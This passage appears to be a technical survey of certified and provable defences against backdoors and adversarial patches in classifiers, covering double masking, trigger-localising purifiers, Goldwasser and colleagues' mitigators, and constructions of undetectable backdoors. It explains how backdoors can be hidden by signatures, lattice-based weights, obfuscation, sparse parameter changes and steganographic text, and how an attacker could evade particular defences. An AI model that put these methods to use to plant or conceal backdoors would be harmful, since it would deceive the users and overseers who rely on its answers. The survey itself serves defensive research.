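For a 32-by-32-pixel photo and a 3-by-3-pixel patch, a 3-by-3 grid needs masks that are 12 pixels wide and start 10 pixels apart, numbered here from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right. Suppose the church photo has a trigger near the bottom right corner, where only mask 9 covers it, and the model answers "dog" whenever the whole trigger is visible.

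| Masks on the triggered photo | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8, one at a time | "dog" eight times |
| 9 alone | "church" |
| 9 with each of 1 to 9 | "church" nine times |

The algorithm returns "church", although "dog" would have won a simple first-round vote by eight to one. An attacker can't defeat step 2 by making the model answer "truck" when mask 3 is present. Masks 3 and 9 together hide the trigger, so the model answers "church" and "truck" fails the check.

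The method can fail if the masks hide too much of the church. Suppose the model labels the clean photo "garage" when masks 5 and 9 are both applied. In step 2, adding mask 5 to mask 9 then produces "garage", so mask 9's "church" label fails the check and step 3 returns "dog". A defender with the clean photo could find this in advance by testing all 45 pairs of masks, or 666 pairs if there were 36 masks.

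### Certified accuracy since 2021

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test photos that meet the two-mask condition. It is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on those photos under any attack with a patch of the assumed size. For a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet and 83.9% accuracy on clean photos. The best earlier method in their comparison had 26.0% certified accuracy and 54.6% clean accuracy. Most earlier methods required classifiers whose internal features each depend on a small part of the picture, which limited their accuracy.

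*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure for the same task, 75.5%. The method uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them cover any patch. If the labels disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly k times, or the most common label if there is none. However, the theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that this rule picks the right label. In the nine-mask example, where k = 1, suppose the trigger is further left, so that mask 8 hides two of its three columns, and that this is enough to disable it. "Church" now occurs twice and "dog" seven times. No label occurs exactly once, so the rule returns "dog", while double masking still returns "church".

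The 75.5% is therefore not a proven rate of recovery. Lyu and colleagues also list 64.9%, only slightly above the 2021 result, for MSGreedyCutout, which improves double masking by training the classifier on partly hidden photos. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 73.6% for a 2% patch, but its certificate guarantees a warning, not the right label.

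Certified accuracy can be far lower when a small detail determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied double masking to German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Two ordinarily trained classifiers had certified accuracies of 1.7% and 4.8%. With the first, none of the 651 speed-limit signs met the condition for certification, because a single mask can hide the digits. Training on signs covered by the defence's pairs of masks raised these accuracies to 53.5% and 60.0%, but a defender who has to use a vendor's model cannot train it this way.

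Researchers have also extended double masking to other kinds of model. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts it to classifiers that assign several labels to a photo. *CertVLA* (2026) uses pairs of masks to protect robot controllers that turn images and instructions into actions. In a physical test, a patch cut one controller's success rate from 90% to 40%. The defended controller had a certified success rate of 30%, and that certificate also depends on a calibrated range of behaviour.

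### Certifying a photo that may carry a trigger

The two-mask condition concerns the clean photo, but a deployed system receives a photo that may already have a patch on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that running the same check on the received photo, with the model's own label in place of the unknown clean one, cannot provide a guarantee when a patch has changed the model's label. If the clean photo passes the check, the patched photo always fails, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label.

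Their solution uses more masks. When a photo seems to carry a patch, the defence looks for one mask after which adding any three others leaves the label unchanged. They prove that the defence then gives the same label to every photo that differs from the received one by a single patch. The clean photo is one of these, so it gets the same label as the received photo.

In a test on ImageNet with 16-by-16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the photo, Zhou and colleagues' method correctly certified 35.1% of the photos whose label the attack had changed. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. The method can guarantee in advance that every patched version of a photo will receive a certificate only if the clean photo keeps its label under every combination of four masks. This condition held for 38.7% of photos against 16-by-16 patches and 15.6% against 32-by-32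 patches.

Unlike the original theorem, this one guarantees agreement, not correctness.

### When the classifier has a backdoor

Neither theorem depends on how the classifier was trained, so both apply to a backdoored classifier if the trigger fits inside a mask. Both do require the classifier to be deterministic.

A defender with black-box access can check two-mask correctness by querying the model, but needs clean photos with known labels. A zero-shot defender, who has no such photos, can still run double masking but won't know what share of photos it protects. Even if certified accuracy is high, a malicious supplier could make two-mask correctness fail for a few photos they care about.

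Sun and colleagues ran PatchCleanser on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with various patch triggers. On average, clean accuracy was 89.9%, but PA was only 43.9% and ASR was 55.0%. They attribute this to unreliable labels on masked photos, which disrupted the second-round check as "garage" did in the nine-mask example. A variant they designed raised PA to 86.1% but cut clean accuracy to 57.6%. *BadEncoder* (2021) found another certified patch defence, PatchGuard, insufficient against its backdoor. It also notes that such certificates allow a different trigger for each photo, whereas a backdoor attack uses the same trigger for every photo. Certified accuracy may therefore understate how well a defence works against one fixed trigger.

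A supplier who expects double masking could also make the mask itself a trigger. Suppose the model answers "dog" whenever it sees a black square the size of a mask. It then labels every masked photo "dog", so the labels agree in step 1 and the defence returns "dog" even for clean photos that the undefended model gets right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because two-mask correctness fails for every photo that isn't of a dog. A defender with some labelled photos would notice the errors immediately. The certificate of Zhou and colleagues would not reveal the problem, because further masks never change the label from "dog". It would certify "dog" for the church photo, which is also the defended model's label for the clean original.

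The supplier could hide this better by making the black square work only in snowy scenes. Two-mask correctness could then hold for every photo in a summer test set but fail for every snowy photo.

The defender can make such an attack harder by filling the masks differently. The proof holds for any filling that a fixed procedure computes from the pixels outside the masks, since those pixels are the same with and without the trigger. The defender could use a colour picked after receiving the model, or a masked autoencoder's reconstruction. Two-mask correctness then has to hold with that filling.

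### Larger patches and several patches

The guarantee can disappear if the patch is one pixel wider than assumed. In the nine-mask example, the first mask in each row ends at column 12 and the second starts at column 11. A 4-by-4 patch covering columns 10 to 13 doesn't fit inside either mask. All nine masked photos may then still show enough of the trigger to produce "dog", in which case the algorithm returns "dog" in step 1.

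The defender can assume a larger patch but then needs larger masks. In the ImageNet tests of Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy was 46.1% for 64-by-64 patches and 20.5% for 112-by-112 patches, which cover a quarter of the photo. Certified accuracy was also lower when the defense had to cover more patch shapes. On 500 photos, it was 68.2% for square patches covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for all rectangles up to that area.

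Several patches are harder to defend against than one. If the attacker puts a working trigger in each of two opposite corners, any single mask from the grid leaves at least one visible, so every masked copy can be labeled "dog". To cover K patches, the defender must use combinations of K masks in each round, and the clean photo must keep its label under every combination of 2K masks. With 36 masks, the defender must check 66,711 combinations for two patches, compared with 666 for one. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of the 500 photos against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against one 2% patch.

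Some known backdoors use four small checkerboards, one in each corner of the photo. A guarantee against all four would require the classifier to label the photo correctly under any eight masks, and in the nine-mask grid, eight masks leave at most a tenth of the photo visible. Sun and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose triggers are coloured curves, often in several fragments. PatchCleanser's PA against it was 25.6% on CIFAR-10.

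*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched ordinary models for patterns that act like triggers but that no one planted. PatchCleanser certified close to 0% of the cases studied, which the paper attributes to the patterns being large or widely spread. If the trigger is a blended overlay or a warp of the whole image, a mask would have to hide the entire image to be certain of covering it.

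### Guessing where the trigger is

Februus and BDMAE don't require the patch's size in advance. They estimate where the trigger is and replace that part of the image.

Februus, the method of Doan and colleagues, assumes that the trigger is the region with the most influence on the model's answer. To find it, the method uses GradCAM, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. The last convolutional layer of the classifier produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that show where the network has detected certain patterns. GradCAM measures how much the score of the predicted class would change with each map, and averages this over the map to get a weight. The heat map is then

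H = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

where aᵢ is a feature map and wᵢ its weight. Februus removes the most influential region, using a sensitivity setting that the defender chooses, and puts a plain box in its place. Without further repair, this can lower accuracy by as much as 10%, so a generative network trained on photos with randomly placed holes fills in the box.

BDMAE uses labels and reconstructions instead of gradients. Its initial scores for the 14-by-14 grid of squares are noisy, so it refines them by assuming that triggers are usually connected shapes. Starting from the highest-scoring square, it grows a region, favouring squares next to those already included, until the region contains half of the suspicious squares. It then reconstructs this region and queries the model. If the label changes, BDMAE raises the scores inside the region and lowers those of the other suspicious squares.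 If the label stays the same, it does the opposite. After ten rounds, it reconstructs the squares that score above each of five thresholds and combines the results. It raises the thresholds if necessary so that it never replaces more than a quarter of the squares.

No theorem ensures that either method selects the whole trigger. If a method misses one trigger pixel, a backdoored model can respond to that pixel. The attacker may have influenced the gradients or labels that guide the search, which is why Doan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew their method.

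Covering the whole trigger is still not enough for a guarantee, because the trigger can influence what else the method removes. It might lead BDMAE to replace the church tower as well as the patch. To rule out a wrong label, the defender would have to check every region the method might choose, and there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to choose a quarter of the 196 squares. Double masking avoids this problem by using a fixed set of masks.

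Guessing can still work better in practice against ordinary patch triggers. In the CIFAR-10 tests where PatchCleanser had a PA of 43.9%, BDMAE reached 91.1%, though BDMAE does much worse against some overlays.

A more recent method can miss a trigger even when it examines the right region. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, divide the photo into objects and textures, refill each candidate region separately and flag those that change the model's label. They acknowledge that a dominant trigger can keep the method from detecting a weaker one. The method can also miss both triggers when they are equally strong. If either is enough to produce "dog", refilling only one leaves the label unchanged.

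## Guarantees that rest on the task instead of the trigger

Noise protects against short triggers and masks against confined ones, but the mitigators that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024 need no limit on the trigger because they rely on a simple pattern in the correct labels. The researchers define a backdoor as any malicious choice among the models that are accurate enough on average. This includes models with no trigger, such as the tax screener with its secret list. So far, the guarantees cover only tasks much simpler than recognising photos.

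### Correcting a program without finding its faults

The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture on the paper, coauthor Vafa (2026) illustrates it with a calculator that is occasionally wrong. To compute 595 + 1431, the user picks a random number r and has the calculator add 595 + r to 1431 − r. If r is 312, it adds 907 and 1119. The correct total is still 2026, but the question is now random, so the calculator probably gets it right. The user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common answer, without learning which sums the calculator gets wrong.

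Goldwasser and colleagues compare this approach to washing hands. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

The calculator method works for faults scattered at random, but not for faults an attacker has placed. Every pair of numbers the calculator receives adds up to 2026, so a calculator that gets only that total wrong will fail every time. An accuracy test would probably miss this fault, since few sums have that total.

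A safer method uses two independent random numbers, u and v. The calculator adds 595 + u to 1431 + v, then adds u to v, and the user subtracts the second result from the first by hand. If the arithmetic wraps around at some large number, as on a clock, each of the two additions is equally likely to be any possible addition. An attacker who corrupts 1% of all additions then spoils at most 2% of the attempts, whichever two numbers the user wants to add.

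A mitigator for a machine-learning model needs the same property. Each query must look like an ordinary random input, and the answers together must determine the label of the original input.

### What makes a mitigator secure

The mitigator has black-box access to the suspect model f and, in some versions, to random labelled examples of the task. Each task also has a canonical output, which is a model, or a distribution over models, that the defender would be happy to use and that does not depend on f. A mitigator is secure if two conditions hold for every f whose average error is below a set limit ε₀:

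1. The mitigator's output is nearly the same as the canonical output.
2. The mitigator's output is accurate on average.

The task fixes the canonical output before the attacker chooses f. The attacker may know exactly how the mitigator works and may choose both f and the input x*, but users still get almost the same answers from a malicious model as from an honest one, as long as both meet the accuracy limit.

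In *Backdoors in ML*, their notes of Vafa's lecture, Alam and Saalmann (2026) express the first condition with a simulator, an imaginary procedure that has access to clean data but not to the suspect model. If its answers are almost the same as the mitigator's, the mitigator's answers contain almost nothing that the attacker put into the model. Alam and Saalmann also require the mitigator to use far fewer resources than training a new model on clean data, because otherwise the defender could just retrain.

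This guarantee compares two models on the same input, whereas the agreement guarantee for a purifier compares one model's answers to two versions of a photo.

In the strongest sense, "nearly the same" means that the total variation distance between the actual and canonical outputs is negligible. For numerical labels, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker sense, in which the answer for every input is within δ of the canonical value, except with negligible probability. This leaves the attacker some control within that range. If a bank approves loans with scores above 0.5 and an applicant's canonical score is 0.49, raising the score by 0.02 gets the loan approved.

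Random rounding can reduce this control. The mitigator adds a random offset to its answer and rounds down to a multiple of βδ, where the defender chooses β. The answer's distribution is then within about 1/β of a canonical distribution in total variation, but the error can grow to (1 + β)δ. With β = 10, the distance is about 0.1 and the error is at most 11δ.

A global mitigator returns a complete new model. A local mitigator receives one input x* and returns only a label for that input, which can take far fewer resources. Like a purifier, a local mitigator operates between the user and the model at run time.

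### What the defender can check

The guarantee has two preconditions. The first is that the suspect model is accurate on average. The defender can test this with random labelled examples, and the number needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε₀². If the model makes no errors on 1,000 examples, the defender can be 99.9% confident that its error rate is below 0.7%. The test only has to confirm the average accuracy that the mitigator relies on, so it does not have to find the backdoor. However, a defender with no labelled examples cannot run the test, so the full procedure is not zero-shot.

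The second precondition is that the correct labels are a certain kind of function of the input, such as a nearly linear one. Goldwasser and colleagues note that defenders can sometimes test this too, but in general they have to assume it. Unlike an assumption about the trigger, this one does not require guessing what the attacker will do, because the attacker does not control the task. The guarantee does not apply if the labels do not have the assumed form.

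The constructions also require inputs from a known distribution, which is uniform in all the paper's theorems. The paper also proves that no mitigator can beat training from scratch on every task, so some restriction on the task is unavoidable.

### Two points on a line

In a linear task, each input is a list of n numbers, and the correct label is close to h(x) = w·x + b for some fixed weights w and constant b. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

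The calculator method would query the model at a random point u and at x* − u. But x* − u may lie outside the region. For example, if inputs range from 0 to 1, then x* = 0.3 and u = 0.8 give −0.5. Even when x* − u is inside the region, its distribution depends on x*, so an attacker who targets x* can corrupt the points that are likely to be queried.

The local mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids both problems by choosing two points on a line through x*:

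1. Pick a point x uniformly from the region. Draw a line from x* through x to the boundary, and call its length t.
2. Pick a second point x′ on this line, at a random distance r′ from x*. The probability density of r′ is n·r′ⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ.
3. Query the model at both points. Let r be the distance from x* to x, and let λ = r/(r − r′). The estimate for x* is (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′).
4. Discard the estimate if λ is larger than 4n in absolute value. Repeat the procedure many times and return the median of the remaining estimates.

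For example, let h(x) = 2x + 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The correct label of x* = 0.3 is 1.6, but the attacker has made the model output 9 there. Suppose the mitigator draws the points 0.6 and 0.9. Then r = 0.3, r′ = 0.6 and λ = −1, so the estimate is 2f(0.6) − f(0.9). The table shows the estimate for different model outputs.

| f(0.6) | f(0.9) | Estimate for 0.3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 0 |
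| 2.25 | 2.85 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| 9.00 | 2.80 | 15.20 | 13.60 |

With exact answers, the estimate is right despite the corrupted value at 0.3, because the mitigator never queries that point. Errors of +0.05 and −0.05 combine into an error of 0.15. In the last row, the mitigator happens to query another corrupted point, and the estimate is useless. Taking the median protects against such cases as long as they are a minority.

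They are a minority because x and x′ are each uniformly distributed over the whole region. In one dimension, for example, the first point lies to the right of 0.3 with probability 0.7, and the second is then uniform between 0.3 and 1. Otherwise, both points lie between 0 and 0.3. Overall, the second point is uniform between 0 and 1, just like the first. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of all inputs, each query therefore has a 1% chance of landing on a corrupted input, whatever x* is.

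In more than one dimension, a uniform choice along the line would put x′ too close to x* too often. If the region is a disc and x* is its centre, the points more than half a radius from x* make up three quarters of the area, so x′ has to fall there three quarters of the time. The density in step 2 ensures this, and the paper's correlated sampling lemma proves that it gives x′ the right distribution for every bounded convex region with non-zero volume and every x* in it.

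The resulting theorem allows the model to be arbitrarily wrong on 1% of inputs and the true labels to differ from h on 1% of inputs. Either point in a pair can be bad in either way, so at most 4% of pairs are bad. The rule in step 4 keeps at least an eighth of all pairs, so at most 32% of the pairs it keeps are bad. With 3,200 pairs, the probability that the median falls outside the promised range is at most 0.02% for any n.

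In this construction the canonical output is h itself. The attacker may pick one of the rare inputs whose true label differs from h, and the mitigator's answer then matches h instead of the true label.

### How errors grow with dimension

The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of h(x*), but it requires both the model and h to be within δ/20n of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. The allowed error therefore shrinks as the number of dimensions, n, grows.

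The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. With n = 3,072, the number of colour values in a 32-by-32 image, x and x′ each fall in the outermost 0.075% of the line 90% of the time. The two points are close together and usually far from x*, so extrapolating from them turns a small error in either answer into a large error at x*. For half of all pairs, |λ| exceeds about 4,400, so an error of 0.001 in f(x′) shifts the estimate by more than 4.

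For a task with few input variables, the loss of accuracy may be acceptable. Suppose a credit score is a linear function of ten numbers, and the model is accurate to 0.01 points on 99% of inputs. The final error for every applicant is at most 200 times that, or 2 points.

However, a defender could also learn such a simple rule from scratch. The number of labelled examples needed to fit a linear function is roughly proportional to n. The mitigator needs no labels, but the accuracy test needs several hundred. For a task with ten input variables, fitting a new rule may therefore take fewer labels than testing the old model. The mitigator saves labels only when there are many more variables, which is also when the errors grow most. It also uses 6,400 model queries per input in the setting with 3,200 pairs, so it suits defenders who can easily query the model many times but have difficulty getting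 correct labels.

### Limiting the attacker's remaining influence

The attacker can choose where the basic mitigator's answer falls within the range of ±δ. In the line example, errors of +0.05 at 0.6 and −0.05 at 0.9 lie on a line that reaches +0.15 at 0.3. If the model's error follows that line everywhere, every pair of points gives the same wrong estimate, and so does the median. This would break the accuracy limit for many inputs near x* in one dimension, but almost no inputs are near x* in thousands of dimensions, so the attacker can do it there unnoticed.

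Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this in a second version, which also assumes that the true labels equal h(x) plus random noise that is independent of x, symmetric around zero and rarely large. The model's errors can still be malicious.

The defender takes random labelled examples and measures how far the model's answers are from the true labels. It multiplies these differences by the appropriate weights to find how much the attacker's errors shift an estimate, then subtracts this shift from an estimate made with a different pair of points. The results are symmetric around h(x*), so the attacker can make them more scattered but can't shift their average.

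The mitigator combines the results by dividing them into batches, finding the median of each batch and averaging the medians. Statisticians more often average each batch and take the median of the averages, but that could fail here because up to a third of the results may be wildly wrong. Most batches could contain at least one of these results, which would ruin their averages.

The second version also reduces the growth in error. For large enough n, it turns an error of δ/n into one of δ/n^(1/10), whereas the basic version allows an error of about δ or more. It uses √n · ln n labelled examples, or about 445 for n = 3,072. At that size, however, the theorem's more detailed formula gives an error of 1.33δ, not the 0.45δ that δ/n^(1/10) gives. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of a larger error is also above 1, so there is no guarantee about the size of the error. The lack of bias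 does not depend on n being large.

### Tasks with polynomial labels

The same approach works for polynomials, in which inputs can be multiplied together. The degree d is the largest number of factors in any term. Along a line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in a single variable, which d + 1 values are enough to determine.

Alam and Saalmann start with a version in modular arithmetic, which is easier because any step size along the line is allowed. Suppose f(x) = x² + 1 modulo 7, and the defender wants f(3). A random step of 2 gives the points 5, 0 and 2, since 7 and 9 wrap around to 0 and 2. The correct values there are 5, 1 and 5. For any polynomial of degree 2, the value one step before three equally spaced points is 3 times the first point's value, minus 3 times the second's, plus the third's. This gives 15 − 3 + 5 = 17, which is 3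 modulo 7. Calculating f(3) directly gives 3² + 1 = 10, which is also 3 modulo 7.

Each of the d + 1 points is uniformly distributed on its own, so if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3. Each answer is either exactly right or wrong, so there are no small errors to grow.

With real numbers, equally spaced points have the wrong distribution, and the model's answers are only approximately right. Goldwasser and colleagues use their correlated sampling lemma to draw d + 1 points on a line through x*, fit a polynomial to the model's answers at those points, and take the median estimate over many lines. Fitting can multiply the model's errors by O(nd²)^d, so for a final error of δ, the proof allows the model an error of only δ/(4(80nd²)^d). For n = 3,072 and d = 2, the model would have to be about 4 trillion times as accurate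 as the final answer.

Much of this growth is unavoidable if the answer has to be close to the true polynomial. For example, consider the polynomials 0 and 1 − ‖x‖² on a ball of radius 1, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. They differ by 1 at the centre but, for n = 3,072, by less than 0.02 on all but a trillionth of the ball. If the inputs are uniform over the ball, a model that always answers 0 is therefore very accurate for both tasks, and the defender can't learn by querying it whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

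An earlier self-correction method for real polynomials, by Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, increased error much more. It also assumed that the model was close to a polynomial at every input, which rules out backdoors.

### Rules with a few strong terms

The paper's global mitigator is for inputs made up of n yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, with every combination equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of features. A majority vote among three features, for example, is

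h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The weights in this sum are the function's Fourier coefficients. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. The majority vote is Fourier-heavy with τ = ½, even if the input has hundreds of other features that don't affect the answer.

The mitigator first queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, to list the products with large coefficients. It then discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from clean labelled examples. The new model is the sum of the listed products, each multiplied by its new coefficient.

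This is secure because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list. If the average squared errors of the model and of h are both at most (τ/6)², their coefficients differ by at most τ/3. The model's coefficient is therefore at least 2τ/3 for any product that appears in h and at most τ/3 for any other product. Except with negligible probability, the algorithm lists every product whose coefficient is above 2τ/3 and none whose coefficient is below τ/2. The attacker has no other way to influence the result, so the result's total variation distance from the canonical output is negligible.

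For yes-or-no labels, the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)², or 0.17% for the majority vote. Suppose an attacker makes the model answer +1 whenever ten other features are all −1. This happens for one input in 1,024, and half of those inputs have the label +1 anyway, so the error rate is only about 0.05%. No coefficient changes by more than 0.001, and the list stays the same. If each new estimate of the four coefficients is within 0.2 of the true value, the sum of the four terms weighted by these estimates has the same sign as the correct label for every input, with or without the trigger.

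For some more complicated rules, such as decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, this takes much less computation than learning from scratch. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples, but the mitigator can recover one efficiently by querying an accurate model. But when n = 1,000, τ is 0.002 and the model may be wrong on at most about 3 inputs in 100 million. Confirming that accuracy would take hundreds of millions of labelled examples.

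### The distance from image classification

Image classification does not meet the conditions of any of these theorems. The set of all possible 32-by-32 images is convex, but an image drawn uniformly from it looks like coloured static. A model could label 99% of such images correctly and still mislabel every photo of a church. The set of natural photos is not convex, since averaging a photo of a church with a photo of a dog produces a double exposure rather than a natural photo.

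The labels also don't fit a linear function. If "church" is 1 and "not a church" is −1, the correct label jumps from one value to the other, whereas a linear function passes through all the values in between. A high-degree polynomial could come closer to a jump, but the allowed error shrinks exponentially as the degree increases.

Even if the labels were linear, few models would be precise enough. To get an answer within 0.5 for a 32-by-32 image, the model's errors would have to be below 0.5/61,440, or about 0.000008, on 99% of inputs. Rounding a score near 1 to a common 16-bit number format can cause an error of about 0.0002.

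The linear mitigator also differs from image cleaning in that it almost never queries the model near the photo. It can therefore withstand an attacker who corrupts the model's outputs on every input near the photo, which randomized smoothing cannot. But to label a photo of a church, it would have to infer the label from the model's outputs on random noise, which is possible only if one simple formula covers both.

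The mitigator also leaves the trigger in place and gives the canonical label of the input as received. In the tax example of Goldwasser and colleagues, the secret trigger is a way of writing an address, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". A sound rule for detecting fraud doesn't depend on how the address is written, so the mitigated answer is the same for both. If the trigger changed the reported income, the canonical answer might change too. For the retriever photo with an added tennis ball, a mitigator could correctly answer "tennis ball", although the clean photo's label is "retriever".

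The proofs also assume that the model is a fixed function, which may not be true if a vendor runs it on its own servers. Each pair of queries lies on a line through x*, so a vendor who sees two pairs can find x* where the lines cross and then change the answers to later queries. The guarantee is therefore safest for a defender who runs a private copy of the model, even though the method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

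### Extensions since 2024

Goldwasser and colleagues published the work at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, in June 2025. They named finding broader families of tasks that are common in real data as a central next step. Another was using the model's internal structure, which their methods ignore.

*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that discovers relations like the one behind the calculator method. One is for the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which many models use to turn a score into a probability. The odds, σ/(1 − σ), equal eᶻ, so the odds at z are the odds at z + r divided by the odds at r. A defender could use this relation to extend the linear mitigator to logistic regression, where the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the input. But small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 would cause large errors in the odds, since a change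 from 0.999 to 0.998 roughly halves them.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) uses a similar technique against adversarial examples. Its local corrector queries a classifier and returns the answers of a nearby classifier that has fewer inputs close to the boundary between labels. The guarantee assumes that the original classifier outputs the sign of a polynomial and that noise rarely changes its answer. An honest training procedure can ensure this, but a malicious supplier has no reason to, so the result does not directly apply to backdoors.

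Kaneko's 2026 results on reconstructing a trigger rule do not extend the mitigators either. Kaneko treats removing a behaviour without identifying its trigger as a separate problem.

In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann still listed the main questions as open. These questions include what mathematical structure mitigation requires, how well it can work in practice, and whether it can be combined with randomized smoothing. Another is whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, so that the answer for one text would follow from the answers for other, random texts. A mitigator for photos would need a similar relation between one photo's label and the labels of randomly chosen photos.

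## Limits set by computation and by missing structure

Cryptography can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient algorithm finds it. Defences that inspect the model then fail, but a purifier may still disable the backdoor. Other results limit removal itself, mainly for tasks whose correct labels follow no pattern that a defender could use.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures, one that produces a model and a secret key, and one that uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model labels it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability also covers algorithms that read its weights.

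One black-box backdoor construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. In a photo, the signature could occupy the lowest bits of 512 colour values, with the rest of the photo as the message.

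Ordinary photos almost never contain a valid signature, so the model passes accuracy tests. The construction works for any model and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Each photo needs its own signature, so seeing triggered photos does not help anyone make new ones. But someone who reads the weights may notice the signature checker.

The main white-box construction applies to Random Fourier Features, a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a list of random Gaussian weights and b is a random shift. Training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker picks a secret trigger pattern k and draws every g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding k to the input then flips the sign of every unit's output. For example, a unit with g·x + b = 0.1 outputs 0.81 without the trigger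 and −0.81 with it. Since the final layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs, the sign of its result flips too.

Distinguishing these weights from honestly trained ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, on which much of post-quantum cryptography relies. The attacker can run the unmodified training algorithm on clean data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. Unlike the signatures, the pattern k works on every input, so anyone who sees the same photo with and without k can reuse it.

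Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent does not change it. Fine-tuning could not erase a backdoor from such a network. A purifier avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks from any training method, as long as suppliers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Honest suppliers have reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, so an obfuscated network is not suspicious in itself. As with signatures, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

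The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation makes any two programs of the same size look alike if they compute the same function. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for it, but these are still far too slow for practical use. The paper also covers language models. Text has no low-order bits to adjust, so the attacker needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

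### The Sparse Backdoor attack

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, designed an attack for the kinds of image classifier that people actually download, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. It changes the fully connected layers at the end of a trained network. Each column of weights in such a layer feeds one unit. In a few columns per layer, the attacker replaces the weights w with

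w + η + ξ·s

Here η is Gaussian noise, s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random coefficient. The trigger is a faint, fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the image. The term ξ·s carries the trigger's signal through the layers to the target label, and η hides it.

Undetectability is defined by comparison with a clean model, which is the original network with the noise η but without ξ·s. If the original network favours its chosen labels by a large enough margin, the noise does not change its predictions, so a sound detector should accept the clean model.

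Distinguishing the two models is at least as hard as sparse PCA. In that problem, someone receives a set of random vectors and has to decide whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. The reduction turns any successful detector into a solver for this problem:

1. Take the vectors from a sparse PCA problem, scale them and add them to the selected weight columns of a clean network.
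2. If the vectors are pure noise, the result is a reference model. If they contain a hidden direction, it is a backdoored one.
3. Run the detector on the result. Its verdict answers the sparse PCA problem.

Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse PCA when the extra variation is weak and the direction has at most about √d non-zero entries out of d. The main evidence is a link to the planted clique problem, which asks whether a random graph contains a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other. The resulting guarantee is that a detector's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers grow, but the theorem gives no figure for a layer of a particular size.

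On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small Vision Transformer. Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on nine combinations of network and data set, and the detectors' mean advantage was 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning reduced attack success in some cases but not reliably.

The backdoored models' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 1.5 to 8 percentage points below the original models'. If the reference model keeps the original's predictions, a few hundred labelled photos would be enough to distinguish it from a backdoored model that is 8 points less accurate. So when the drop is that large, either the noise η also lowers the reference model's accuracy, or the network is too small for the asymptotic guarantee to be of much use.

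### Failing to detect is not failing to remove

These theorems concern algorithms that try to tell two models apart. A purifier only has to produce a label, so none of the theorems limits what it can do.

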